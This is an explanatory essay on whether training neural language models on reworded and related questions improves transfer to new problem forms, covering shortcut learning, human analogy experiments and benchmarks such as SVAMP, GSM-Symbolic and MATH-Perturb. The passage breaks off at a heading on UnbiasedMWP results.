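# Learning by analogy in neural models: does training on reworded and related questions help with new problem forms?

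## What learning by analogy means for a neural network

Learning by analogy means using a solved problem as a guide to a new one that looks different but works in the same way. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the phrase to ask whether training a neural network on many versions of a problem makes it better at versions that were not in its training data. The question matters to people who build training data, since varied examples cost money to write and check. It also matters to anyone who must judge whether a model with a high test score can solve problems outside that test.

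*Learning by Analogy* (Zhou, Ning and colleagues, 2023) uses a small problem in which a school makes uniforms for 40 students, at 15 dollars a shirt and 10 dollars a pair of pants. The question asks for the total cost. One uniform costs 25 dollars, so 40 cost 1,000 dollars. The school, the students and the prices make up the *scenario*, which is the situation the problem describes, apart from the question. A person writing new problems can change the scenario, the question or both. The changes below are ordered roughly by how much of the original problem they keep.

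1. A *paraphrase*: "Shirts are 15 dollars and pants 10 dollars, and a school needs a set for each of its 40 students. What is the bill?" The wording is new, while the question and the answer stay as they were.
2. New numbers: 60 students, shirts at 12 dollars, pants at 9. The same calculation gives 1,260 dollars.
3. A *related question*: the scenario is the same, but the problem now asks for the cost of all the shirts, which is 600 dollars.
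4. A *structural analogue*: a gardener plants 40 beds with 15 tulips and 10 daffodils in each. How many flowers is that? The school has gone, but the quantities stand in the same relations to one another.
5. A larger instance: three schools of different sizes place orders, and each uniform has six garments. The method is the same and takes more steps.
6. A combination with another method: the supplier takes 10 percent off any order above 800 dollars, so the school pays 900.
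7. A problem that needs a new method: shirts come only in boxes of 12 for 170 dollars and boxes of 7 for 100 dollars. What is the cheapest way to get at least 40? (One large box and four small ones, for 570 dollars.) Sums and products can check that answer, but finding it takes a search through combinations of boxes, and someone who had learned only sums and products would have to invent the search.

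A *problem form* is how a problem is presented and what has to be found, as distinct from the method that solves it. "Transfer to unseen forms" is therefore a different claim for each problem on the list. A model that has only stored the answer 1,000 can get the paraphrase right. If the numbers change, the stored answer fails, but a stored recipe such as "multiply the first number by the sum of the other two" still works. That recipe also solves the garden problem if the numbers come in the same order, but it fails on the cost of the shirts, which looks like a much smaller step. The list is therefore only roughly ordered, and success on a distant-looking problem does not guarantee success on a nearer one. The three-school order tests whether a method holds up over more steps, and the discount tests whether a model can join two methods that it learned separately. The boxes test whether it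 can find a method that its training never supplied. This is by far the strongest claim, and correct answers to paraphrases are not evidence for it, however many there are.

*Transfer* means improvement on a kind of problem that was absent from the training data. To measure improvement, we have to compare the model's results with its results before the extra training, because a capable model may already solve the gardener's problem. It is also hard to establish that a kind of problem was absent if the model has trained on a large share of the public web.

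### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. To train it, a program takes a passage, computes how improbable the model made the text that actually came next (usually as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that text), and adjusts every weight slightly to lower this number. Repeating this over an enormous body of general text produces a general-purpose model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand word problems with worked solutions.

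*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* does not use worked solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The uniform problem suits this method well because a program can easily check whether the final answer is 1,000.

Fine-tuning favours any weights that make the solution text probable, and reinforcement learning favours any attempt that ends with the answer 1,000, so neither method specifies why an answer is right. Suppose that every problem in the training set asks for a total and lists the number of people first. A model could then answer them all correctly by working out what each question asks, or by always multiplying the first number by the sum of the other two, and both approaches would receive the same training signal.

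### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe this situation in general terms in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. As a toy example, they trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between corner and category, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the corners rather than the shapes.

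At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the rule the researchers intended. The usual kind of test could not reveal which rule the network had learned, because researchers commonly split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so any coincidences in the first also hold in the second. Only test items that differ systematically from the training items can distinguish between the rules.

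The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

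More data of the same sort does not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic coincidences that a network can exploit. The location rule would still work if the dataset gained a million more stars in the usual two corners, but not if it gained a modest number in the other corners. The design of the network also matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have learned the location rule.

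In the school uniform example, the kind of variety should therefore matter more than the amount. Training on a thousand paraphrases of the question about the total would only reinforce the recipe, while training on a question about the shirts alone would penalise it. Even then, the network may learn a slightly better shortcut, such as finding the garment named in the question and multiplying the number beside it by 40. That rule would work for the shirts and the pants but not for the garden problem, which has no garments.

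### The radiation problem

The classic experiments on analogy in people used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines while a small group would not. The general divides his army and sends small groups down all the roads at once.

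In one experiment, 76 percent of the students who had read this story found the converging rays, at least in outline, compared with 8 percent of those who had read no story. A third group read about a general who divides his troops in the same way to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and 49 percent of them succeeded. The solution in the parade story is nearly identical, but it overcomes a different difficulty from the doctor's, and this made the students much less likely to succeed.

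All the students who read a story in that experiment knew that it might help. In a later one, Gick and Holyoak had people memorise the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the radiation problem. When a single sentence suggested that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 people solved it. Without that sentence, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were tiny, but the gap is very large, and forgetting does not explain it, because both groups recalled the fortress story about equally well. People remembered the solution and could apply it when prompted, but without a prompt most did not notice that it was relevant. Reviewing this line of work in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) put the typical solution rates at about 10 percent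 with no story, 30 percent with a story but no hint, and 75 percent with both.

*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested ways to help people notice an analogy more often. When people read a single story, it did little good to ask them to summarise it, state the underlying principle for them or show them a diagram. Reading two stories and describing how they were alike worked better. People who did this often arrived at what psychologists call a schema, a general description of the type of problem and its solution, and the quality of that description strongly predicted who went on to solve the radiation problem. The same principles and diagrams also became very useful when people read two stories.

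This result is the main human precedent for training on varied problems, so it matters whether the second story did the work or the comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated them. Of the students who read two analogous stories and compared them, 47 percent found the solution before any hint. Of those who read the same two stories and only summarised them, 16 percent did, no better than students who had compared one relevant story with an irrelevant one. After a hint the two groups were close, at 68 and 74 percent. Comparison had apparently improved the noticing and left the ability to apply the solution where it was. (The groups had 19 people each, and the experimenters could not rule out that comparing simply made people work harder on the stories.)

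The benefit was also easily lost. In their next experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. Unprompted success fell to about 10 percent whether or not people had compared the stories, which is the rate one would expect from people who had not read them. Getting transfer after a week took three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed people to the relevant features, and a radiation problem reworded to bring out what it shared with the stories.

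Holyoak and Koh got far better results with far less effort by making the two problems look alike. Their students had read the radiation problem in a psychology textbook three to seven days earlier. The new problem was about a broken filament inside a sealed light bulb. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass. Without any hint, 81 percent thought of using converging lasers, compared with 10 percent of students whose textbook lacked the radiation problem. A laser resembles an X-ray much more than an army does, and Holyoak and Koh's second experiment confirmed that this kind of surface resemblance helps people retrieve an old solution, even though it has no bearing on whether the solution works. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) nonetheless judged that comparing examples during learning was the best-established way to promote transfer based on shared relations.

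Researchers have since given problems of this kind to language models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, failed to find the converging-rays solution both when it received the radiation problem alone and when the prompt contained distracting stories. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) tested the later GPT-4 by pairing the radiation story with a problem about a factory. The model used the analogy in 1 of 15 runs without a hint and in all 15 with one. On a personnel problem paired with a different story, it used the analogy in 14 of 15 runs without a hint, so it showed the human pattern of needing a hint on only one of the two problems. Both models are long out of date, but repeating the original puzzle on a current model would show little, since the solution has been in textbooks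 for decades and is almost certainly in the training data. These tests also place the story in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training on varied problems changes the weights, and whatever the network gains must persist after the examples are gone.

### Two hypotheses about varied training

Training on varied examples may help a network learn the relations they share. Each example changes the weights. Changes that suit only one wording or story will tend to conflict across examples and partly cancel, while changes that suit the shared relations (such as multiplying the amount per person by the number of people) should add up. If this hypothesis is right, a network gets some of the effect of comparing examples without being told to compare them, and a sufficiently varied training set leaves it with something like a schema.

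The rival hypothesis is that varied training only increases the number of familiar wordings. A large network has room to fit many wordings more or less separately. After training on ten thousand of them, almost any new test item would resemble one the network has already fitted, and it would succeed because of that surface similarity, as Holyoak and Koh's students did with the light bulb story. The results for students who read two stories without comparing them give this hypothesis some support, since those students saw varied examples but showed no benefit until they were given a hint.

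Both hypotheses predict higher scores on test items that resemble the training problems, so a rise on those items doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ for less familiar stories, such as the one about the gardener. If the network has learned the relations, training on shops and schools should help with flower beds nearly as much as with another school. If it has learned surface features, the gain should shrink as the stories get less familiar. A network may also fall between the two, learning to ignore only the features that varied in its training data. For example, after training on a thousand rewordings of the question about the total, it could be unaffected by changes in wording but still answer 1,000 when asked for the price of the shirts.

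## Choosing a test that can show transfer

A researcher who trains a model first and looks for a test afterwards will probably find one on which the score went up. It is safer to choose the test before training and write down what would count as success. For the uniform problem, success might mean that training on shops and schools raises the model's score on garden problems, not only on further uniform orders.

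The researcher should also set the test items aside before anyone writes training questions, and divide the material by scenario. If someone writes ten versions of the uniform problem and splits them at random, some will land in the training set and others in the test, and the model can then score well by remembering that one school. Searching for repeated wording does not fully solve this, because it can miss *semantic duplicates*, training items that share a test item's task or underlying solution but not its wording.

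The researcher needs the model's score before training and the score of a copy trained on the same number of examples without the reworded and related questions. The copy is needed because any extra practice at word problems may help.

### Accuracy, group accuracy and question deletion

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It counts each question separately, even when several concern the same scenario. *Group accuracy*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, is the share of scenarios for which the model answers every question correctly. *Question-deletion accuracy* is how often the model gives the expected answer when it sees the scenario without the question. This measure comes from *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021). Suppose a model answers three questions about the uniforms as follows.

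| Question | Expected answer | Model's answer | Model's answer with the question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the uniforms cost in total? | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What do the shirts cost? | 600 | 600 | 1,000 |
| What do the pants cost? | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Two of the three answers are right, so accuracy is 67 percent. The group gets no credit because the model gave the price of the shirts when asked about the pants. If the model also answered three questions about the garden correctly, its accuracy over all six would be 83 percent and its group accuracy 50 percent.

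Without their questions, the three uniform problems are identical. The model answers 1,000 each time, which matches one of the three expected answers, so its question-deletion accuracy is 33 percent. No model that always gives the same answer to the same text could score higher. On a benchmark with one question per scenario, the model could score 100 percent by working out the total in the same way.

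Group accuracy falls quickly as groups grow. A model that gets each question right 90 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, completes 73 percent of three-question groups (0.9³) and 59 percent of five-question groups. Group scores can therefore be compared only between models tested on the same groups. The measure is good at exposing a stored recipe. A model that always multiplies the first number by the sum of the other two will get some questions about the uniform problem right, but it can never complete the group.

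A high question-deletion score does not by itself show that a model ignores the question. Someone who reads about 40 students and two prices can guess that the missing question asks for the total, and may still answer correctly when asked about the pants instead. A low score can also be uninformative, because a modern chat model may reply that there is no question. The measure works best alongside group accuracy on the same scenarios. A model with a high question-deletion score and low group accuracy is probably relying on the scenario alone. Zhou and colleagues reported all three measures for a small solver trained on one question per scenario. Its accuracy was 63.6 percent and its group accuracy 56.9 percent, and it still gave the expected answer 69.4 percent of the time when the questions were deleted.

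### Paraphrase tests

The mildest test changes only the wording of a problem. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used 300 questions from ARC-Easy and 299 from ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. (ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, is unrelated.) The two models tested were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with about seven billion weights. One model reworded the questions and the other answered them, so neither answered questions written in its own style. The answer options kept their original wording.

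Qwen's accuracy fell from 90 to 84 percent on ARC-Easy and from 89 to 83 percent on ARC-Challenge. Mistral's fell from 84 to 74 percent on ARC-Easy and from 75 to 69 percent on ARC-Challenge. Some rewordings turned a wrong answer into a right one, but more turned a right answer into a wrong one.

These drops probably overstate how much new wording hurts performance. Automatic checks tested whether each paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, but not whether it kept the same meaning. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or lost information. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

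Written reasoning makes models much better at solving reworded problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 32 billion weights on paraphrased problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each model was tested only on problems whose original version it had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. On the English paraphrases, the models solved 70 to 86 percent without reasoning and 99 to 100 percent with it. The scoring was generous, since one correct attempt in ten was enough, but the models clearly did not need the original wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) reported that changing the wording and format of 100 GSM8K problems had little effect on the stronger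 models it tested.

An average drop in accuracy can hide many changes in both directions. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts "flips", cases in which a model solves the original problem but fails the altered one. Its 677 pairs of problems differ only in the characters' names or in the format of a number, such as "60%" and "60 percent". The reverse cases need counting too. If 30 items flip one way and 28 the other, the model is unstable but performs about equally well on both versions.

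A paraphrase test is mainly useful for detecting a failure to transfer. If a model improves on its training problems but not on rewordings of them, it has learned the wording. Passing the test is weak evidence of transfer, since a strong reasoning model would pass before any extra training.

### SVAMP

Patel and colleagues tested whether models used the question at all, starting with two older collections of arithmetic problems, MAWPS and ASDiv-A. The best solver they tried, Graph2Tree, scored 88.7 percent on MAWPS and 82.2 percent on ASDiv-A. When they trained it in the usual way but removed the questions from the test problems, it still scored 77.7 percent and 64.4 percent.

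A simpler network, with no information about word order, reached 77.9 percent on MAWPS with the questions left in. It often relied on a single word. Given a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, it put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied. When John had delivered 24 letters and the number of houses was the unknown, it multiplied again and got 72.

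Patel and colleagues built SVAMP to expose such habits. They took 100 seed problems from ASDiv-A and edited them by hand to make 1,000 problems that need at most two operations each. Some edits change the question. For example, if Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5 and Jack gives her 3, the new version might ask how many pens Mary has now instead of how many Jack has. Other edits change the facts, for instance by having Mary give the pens to Jack. A third group reorders the sentences or adds an irrelevant fact, which should not change the method.

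After training on both older collections, Graph2Tree scored 43.8 percent on SVAMP. SVAMP problems need about as many operations on average as those in ASDiv-A, so the arithmetic was no harder. With the questions deleted, Graph2Tree's score fell to 30.8 percent, less than half the corresponding figure for ASDiv-A, so a model that ignores the question does much worse on SVAMP. The edits that changed the question lowered accuracy the most. Without those 462 problems, the best model's accuracy rose by 13.7 points, which implies that it solved only about 28 percent of them.

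Patel and colleagues also added part of SVAMP to the training data, splitting it by seed problem so that no test item shared a seed with a training item. The best model then reached about 65 percent. This is modest evidence of transfer, because training on certain kinds of edit apparently helped with the same kinds of edit in unseen stories. The result does not show whether the models could handle a new kind of edit.

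The 2021 scores are out of date. SVAMP's problems are shorter and easier than those in GSM8K, and by 2024 GPT-4o could solve about 95 percent of GSM8K problems with altered names and numbers. SVAMP's design is still useful for testing small models, and its lesson about dividing data by seed applies to models of any size.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the altered GSM8K problems for *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filling in each template 50 times. A template for the uniform problem would have *n* students, shirts at *s* dollars and pants at *p* dollars, with *n*(*s* + *p*) as the answer. Each of the 5,000 new problems has the same solution method as its original but different names and numbers. A model that has memorised GSM8K answers should do worse on these problems than on the originals.

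Most of the 25 models did worse, but the size of the drop varied widely. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0 percent on the 100 original questions to an average of 79.1 percent on the altered versions, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0 to 82.1. GPT-4o went from 95.0 to 94.9, and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0 to 94.5. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models had seen some of the test questions in training, and argued more broadly that language models match patterns and do not reason.

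Mirzadeh and colleagues were criticized for treating a score of 87 on 100 questions as exact, when it is uncertain by several points either way. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded in an appendix that their drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they defended their own assumptions.

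Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that lets difficulty vary by template. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change, and for five of those the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the effect in half of the remaining cases. Some models evidently had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with an unfamiliar version of a known problem.

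GSM-Symbolic also has versions that differ more from the original problems. One problem is to find the price of a phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. A longer version adds a second drop after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a discount on large bills. Between the standard and longest versions, accuracy fell from 79.1 to 41.8 percent for Gemma2-9b-it, a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions, but rose from 92.7 to 94.0 percent for o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues then tested transfer directly by fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from templates that were not in the test. The model improved slightly on other problems of that length but got worse on those with two added clauses. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model, but it shows why a transfer test should include longer problems as well as new numbers.

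The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On this set, GPT-4o scored 63.1 percent and o1-preview 77.4 percent. Phi-3-mini fell from 85 percent on the original problems to 18 percent.

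Much of this effect may have come from ambiguous problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new distracting remarks. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then screened the remarks for irrelevance and kept only 117. One rejected remark said that an item had cost 12 euros the month before, and a reader might reasonably use that price in the calculation. On the 117 remaining problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

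The GPT-4o version tested was the same one that had existed in 2024, so model improvements cannot explain why its drop disappeared. However, the audit keeps a remark only if a language model considers it irrelevant, so it may select the distractions that language models find easy. The sample is also small, since 2 points on 117 problems is about two answers. Even so, the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that strong models fail when a problem contains an irrelevant fact.

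### MATH-Perturb

Changing the numbers in a template never requires a new method, so a high score on GSM-Symbolic cannot show whether a model notices when its usual method has stopped working. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve mathematically trained doctoral students edited each problem in two ways. A simple edit keeps the original method working, while a hard edit changes about as little text but makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer, so recalling the old one does not help. A second person checked every new answer.

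In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible trios, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit in consecutive seats, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

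The scores below, in percent, are from early 2025.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The strongest models lost almost nothing on simple edits and about 15 points on hard ones. The last row is most relevant to varied training, because MetaMath's developers had fine-tuned it on rewritten versions of public training problems. It solved 32.3 percent of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2 percent of those from the test set, and simple edits removed nearly all of its advantage on the training problems. This seems to fit the second hypothesis about varied training, that a network learns familiar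 wordings and little else. However, this is only one model from 2023, and the problems were far above its level.

Models may do worse on hard edits because they apply memorised methods that no longer work, or because the new problems often need more advanced mathematics, which could make them harder even for a model that reasons well about method. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied. The rest were ordinary mistakes. On this rough estimate, misapplied methods explain a substantial part of the drop.

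Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Nearly every model then did better on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the worked example helped with some problems but misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Huang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would do similar harm. If the test had contained only simple edits, the worked example would have looked like a clear success.

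Unaltered MATH problems can no longer separate the best models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard since archived, Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026 with 96.4 percent, and the next two models were within half a point. These scores do not show how the models would handle the hard edits. In early 2025, o1-mini solved 94 percent of the original problems but lost 16 points when the edits changed the method needed.

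### The dispute over letter strings

Letter-string puzzles raise the same problem in a purer form, because they need almost no knowledge. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on such puzzles in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on most of their analogy tasks, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

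In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell objected that the alphabet appears in its usual order many times in any large body of text, and that puzzles of this kind have been in print since the 1980s. They therefore gave people and GPT models the same kinds of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet or unfamiliar symbols. For example, if the new alphabet begins *t g b q m r* and *t g b q* changes to *t g b m*, then *g b q m* should change to *g b q r*. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so Lewis and Mitchell did not think the models had simply misunderstood the instructions.

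Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. This requires accurate counting, which language models of the time were known to do poorly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

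The two sides disagree about what the puzzle should measure. If it measures whether a model can find the relation between two strings, the code is a fair aid, because GPT-4 still had to find the relation before writing a program to apply it. If it measures how far the unaided model depends on familiar material, the sharp fall is a real finding and the code hides it. Huang and colleagues faced a similar choice with MATH-Perturb, and banned code because a program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. The models in the letter-string dispute are long out of date, but the dispute still shows that an altered problem should come with a separate check of any new skill it requires. Naming one neighbouring letter was probably too easy a check.

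### Faults that spoil a test

A rewrite may change the correct answer without anyone noticing. If this happens in 5 percent of paraphrases, a perfect model will seem to lose 5 points, nearly as much as Qwen lost on the reworded science questions. An edit meant to change the answer may also leave it the same. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem to see whether models would still give the old answer, but in about 10 percent of cases the old answer was still correct, which made the models look more dependent on memory than they were. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids both faults by altering the text with fixed rules instead of having a language model rewrite it. But such rules cannot produce a new scenario or a new question, so a test of transfer still needs a person to solve each new problem without seeing the expected answer.

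Changes in difficulty are a serious flaw when the claim is that a model does worse on altered problems than on the originals, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic showed. They matter less in a transfer experiment, which compares scores on the same test before and after training, so the problems are equally hard both times. Difficulty can still mislead if the training happens to teach the extra skill that the altered problems require. A model that has practised long multiplication will improve on altered problems with large numbers even if it has learned nothing about their structure.

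Many tests are also too small. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* separate items, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90 percent on 100 items this is 3 points, so the plausible range runs from about 84 to 96 percent, and a gain of 4 points could easily be luck. The formula itself breaks down on small tests. A model that gets 30 out of 30 right has a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. The position paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error bars of this kind usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

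Adding new versions of the same problems improves a test less than adding the same number of new problems. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 problems but only 100 templates, and a model that handles one template wrongly may fail all 50 of its versions. Both 2026 reanalyses allowed for this by resampling whole templates instead of single problems. For group accuracy, the sample size is likewise the number of scenarios. If a test has 300 questions, asking three about each of 100 scenarios tests transfer much better than asking ten about each of 30.

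Comparing results item by item, as well as comparing the two averages, helps show whether a gain could be due to luck. Suppose that, on a test of 300 items, training turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 18 items, or 6 percentage points. If gains and losses were equally likely, the net change would typically be about 6 or 7 items in either direction (the square root of 42, the number of items that changed), so luck is an unlikely explanation. With 100 gains and 82 losses, the net gain would be the same, but luck could easily explain it.

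The last fault is choosing a *control benchmark* that is too hard or too easy for the model. A control benchmark is a second test of the same ability, built independently by other people, that shows whether a gain carries over. If a model scores 25 percent on four-option questions before training, which is what guessing gives, and 26 percent afterwards, it may have failed to transfer anything, or it may have improved only on problems much easier than those in the test. Even when questions have no options, chance is not always close to zero. On SVAMP, a program that always used the most common type of equation scored 11.7 percent. Google's small Gemma2-2b solved 46 percent of the original GSM8K sample but about 1 percent of the longest GSM-Symbolic problems, so it could have learned a good deal from extra training without its score on the longest problems rising. A model that already scores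 95 percent has almost no room to improve. Running the model on several candidate tests before the extra training reveals both problems, and a test on which it gets roughly half the answers right leaves room for the score to rise or fall.

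## Writing several questions about one scenario

The school uniform problem comes from an experiment on whether a network learns more from several questions about a scenario than from one. Zhou and colleagues generated the extra questions automatically, and training on them raised a small solver's accuracy on one test from 34.9 to 62.7 percent. They concluded that the solver had gained "the ability of learning by analogy". The gain is far too large to be luck, but the experiment doesn't rule out two simpler explanations. The solver trained on the extra questions had more data, and many of those questions had the same forms as the test questions.

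Solvers of this generation take a problem and produce an equation, such as 40 × (15 + 10), without writing out their reasoning. An ordinary program then calculates the answer. This solver combined BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with a component that builds the equation as a tree, starting from the final operation. Such solvers have roughly 100 million weights, far fewer than even the seven-billion-weight models in the paraphrase tests.

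### Generating the questions

The pipeline writes new equations by rule, has a neural network write a question for each, and then discards questions that look faulty.

One rule takes any smaller calculation inside the original equation, such as 15 + 10 (the price of one uniform) in 40 × (15 + 10). Another combines pairs of numbers according to their units. It adds, subtracts and divides numbers with the same unit, since totals, differences and ratios are sensible things to ask for, and multiplies numbers with different units. For the uniform problem, this gives five new equations.

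| New equation | Where it comes from | A question that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + 10 = 25 | Part of the original equation, and also two amounts in dollars | What does one uniform cost? |
| 15 − 10 = 5 | Two amounts in dollars | How much more does a shirt cost than a pair of pants? |
| 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 | Two amounts in dollars | How many times the price of the pants is the price of a shirt? |
| 40 × 15 = 600 | Students and dollars | What do the shirts cost? |
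| 40 × 10 = 400 | Students and dollars | What do the pants cost? |

These rules ignore the story. For a factory that makes 750 parts in 6 days, they will multiply parts by days. They also cannot make a problem harder, because every new equation is either a piece of the old one or a single operation on two numbers. The pipeline could never generate "How much more does the school spend on shirts than on pants?", because the answer needs all three numbers, 40 × (15 − 10).

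The network that writes the questions processes the scenario and the equation separately and connects them through the numbers they share. For example, the 15 in the equation starts with the network's representation of the 15 in "15 dollars per shirt". After processing the equation, the network copies the updated representation back into the scenario. Without this exchange, its questions overlapped less with those people had written for the same equations, scoring 54.2 instead of 60.5 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording. The network learned to write questions from UnbiasedMWP, a human-written collection, so the pipeline still relied on people to write some questions.

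In the last stage, an existing solver, MWP-BERT, filters the new problems by generating its five most probable equations for each one. A problem stays if any of these equations gives the same answer as the question's own equation. Five equations worked best. Using three or fewer removed too many good problems, and using seven or eight kept too many bad ones.

Using MWP-BERT to check another solver's training data has a weakness, because MWP-BERT has the same fault that the new questions are meant to correct. In *Don't be Blind to Questions*, Liang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) gave it a scenario in which Mr. Wang cycles to school at 16 kilometres per hour in 0.2 hours, and walks at 4 kilometres per hour. When asked for the distance, it gave the equation for how long he takes to walk. Zhou and colleagues allowed it five guesses because they expected mistakes of this kind, but they report that the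 filter still rejected all the more varied equations they tried. The filter tends to keep questions that an older solver can nearly answer already, which limits how new they can be.

The filter also passes some nonsensical questions. In one published example, a father sends his son 458 dollars a month and the mother sends 447. One of the generated questions asks how much more the mother sends than the father, with 447 − 458 as its equation. MWP-BERT can produce that equation even though the question makes no sense.

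### Results on UnbiasedMWP

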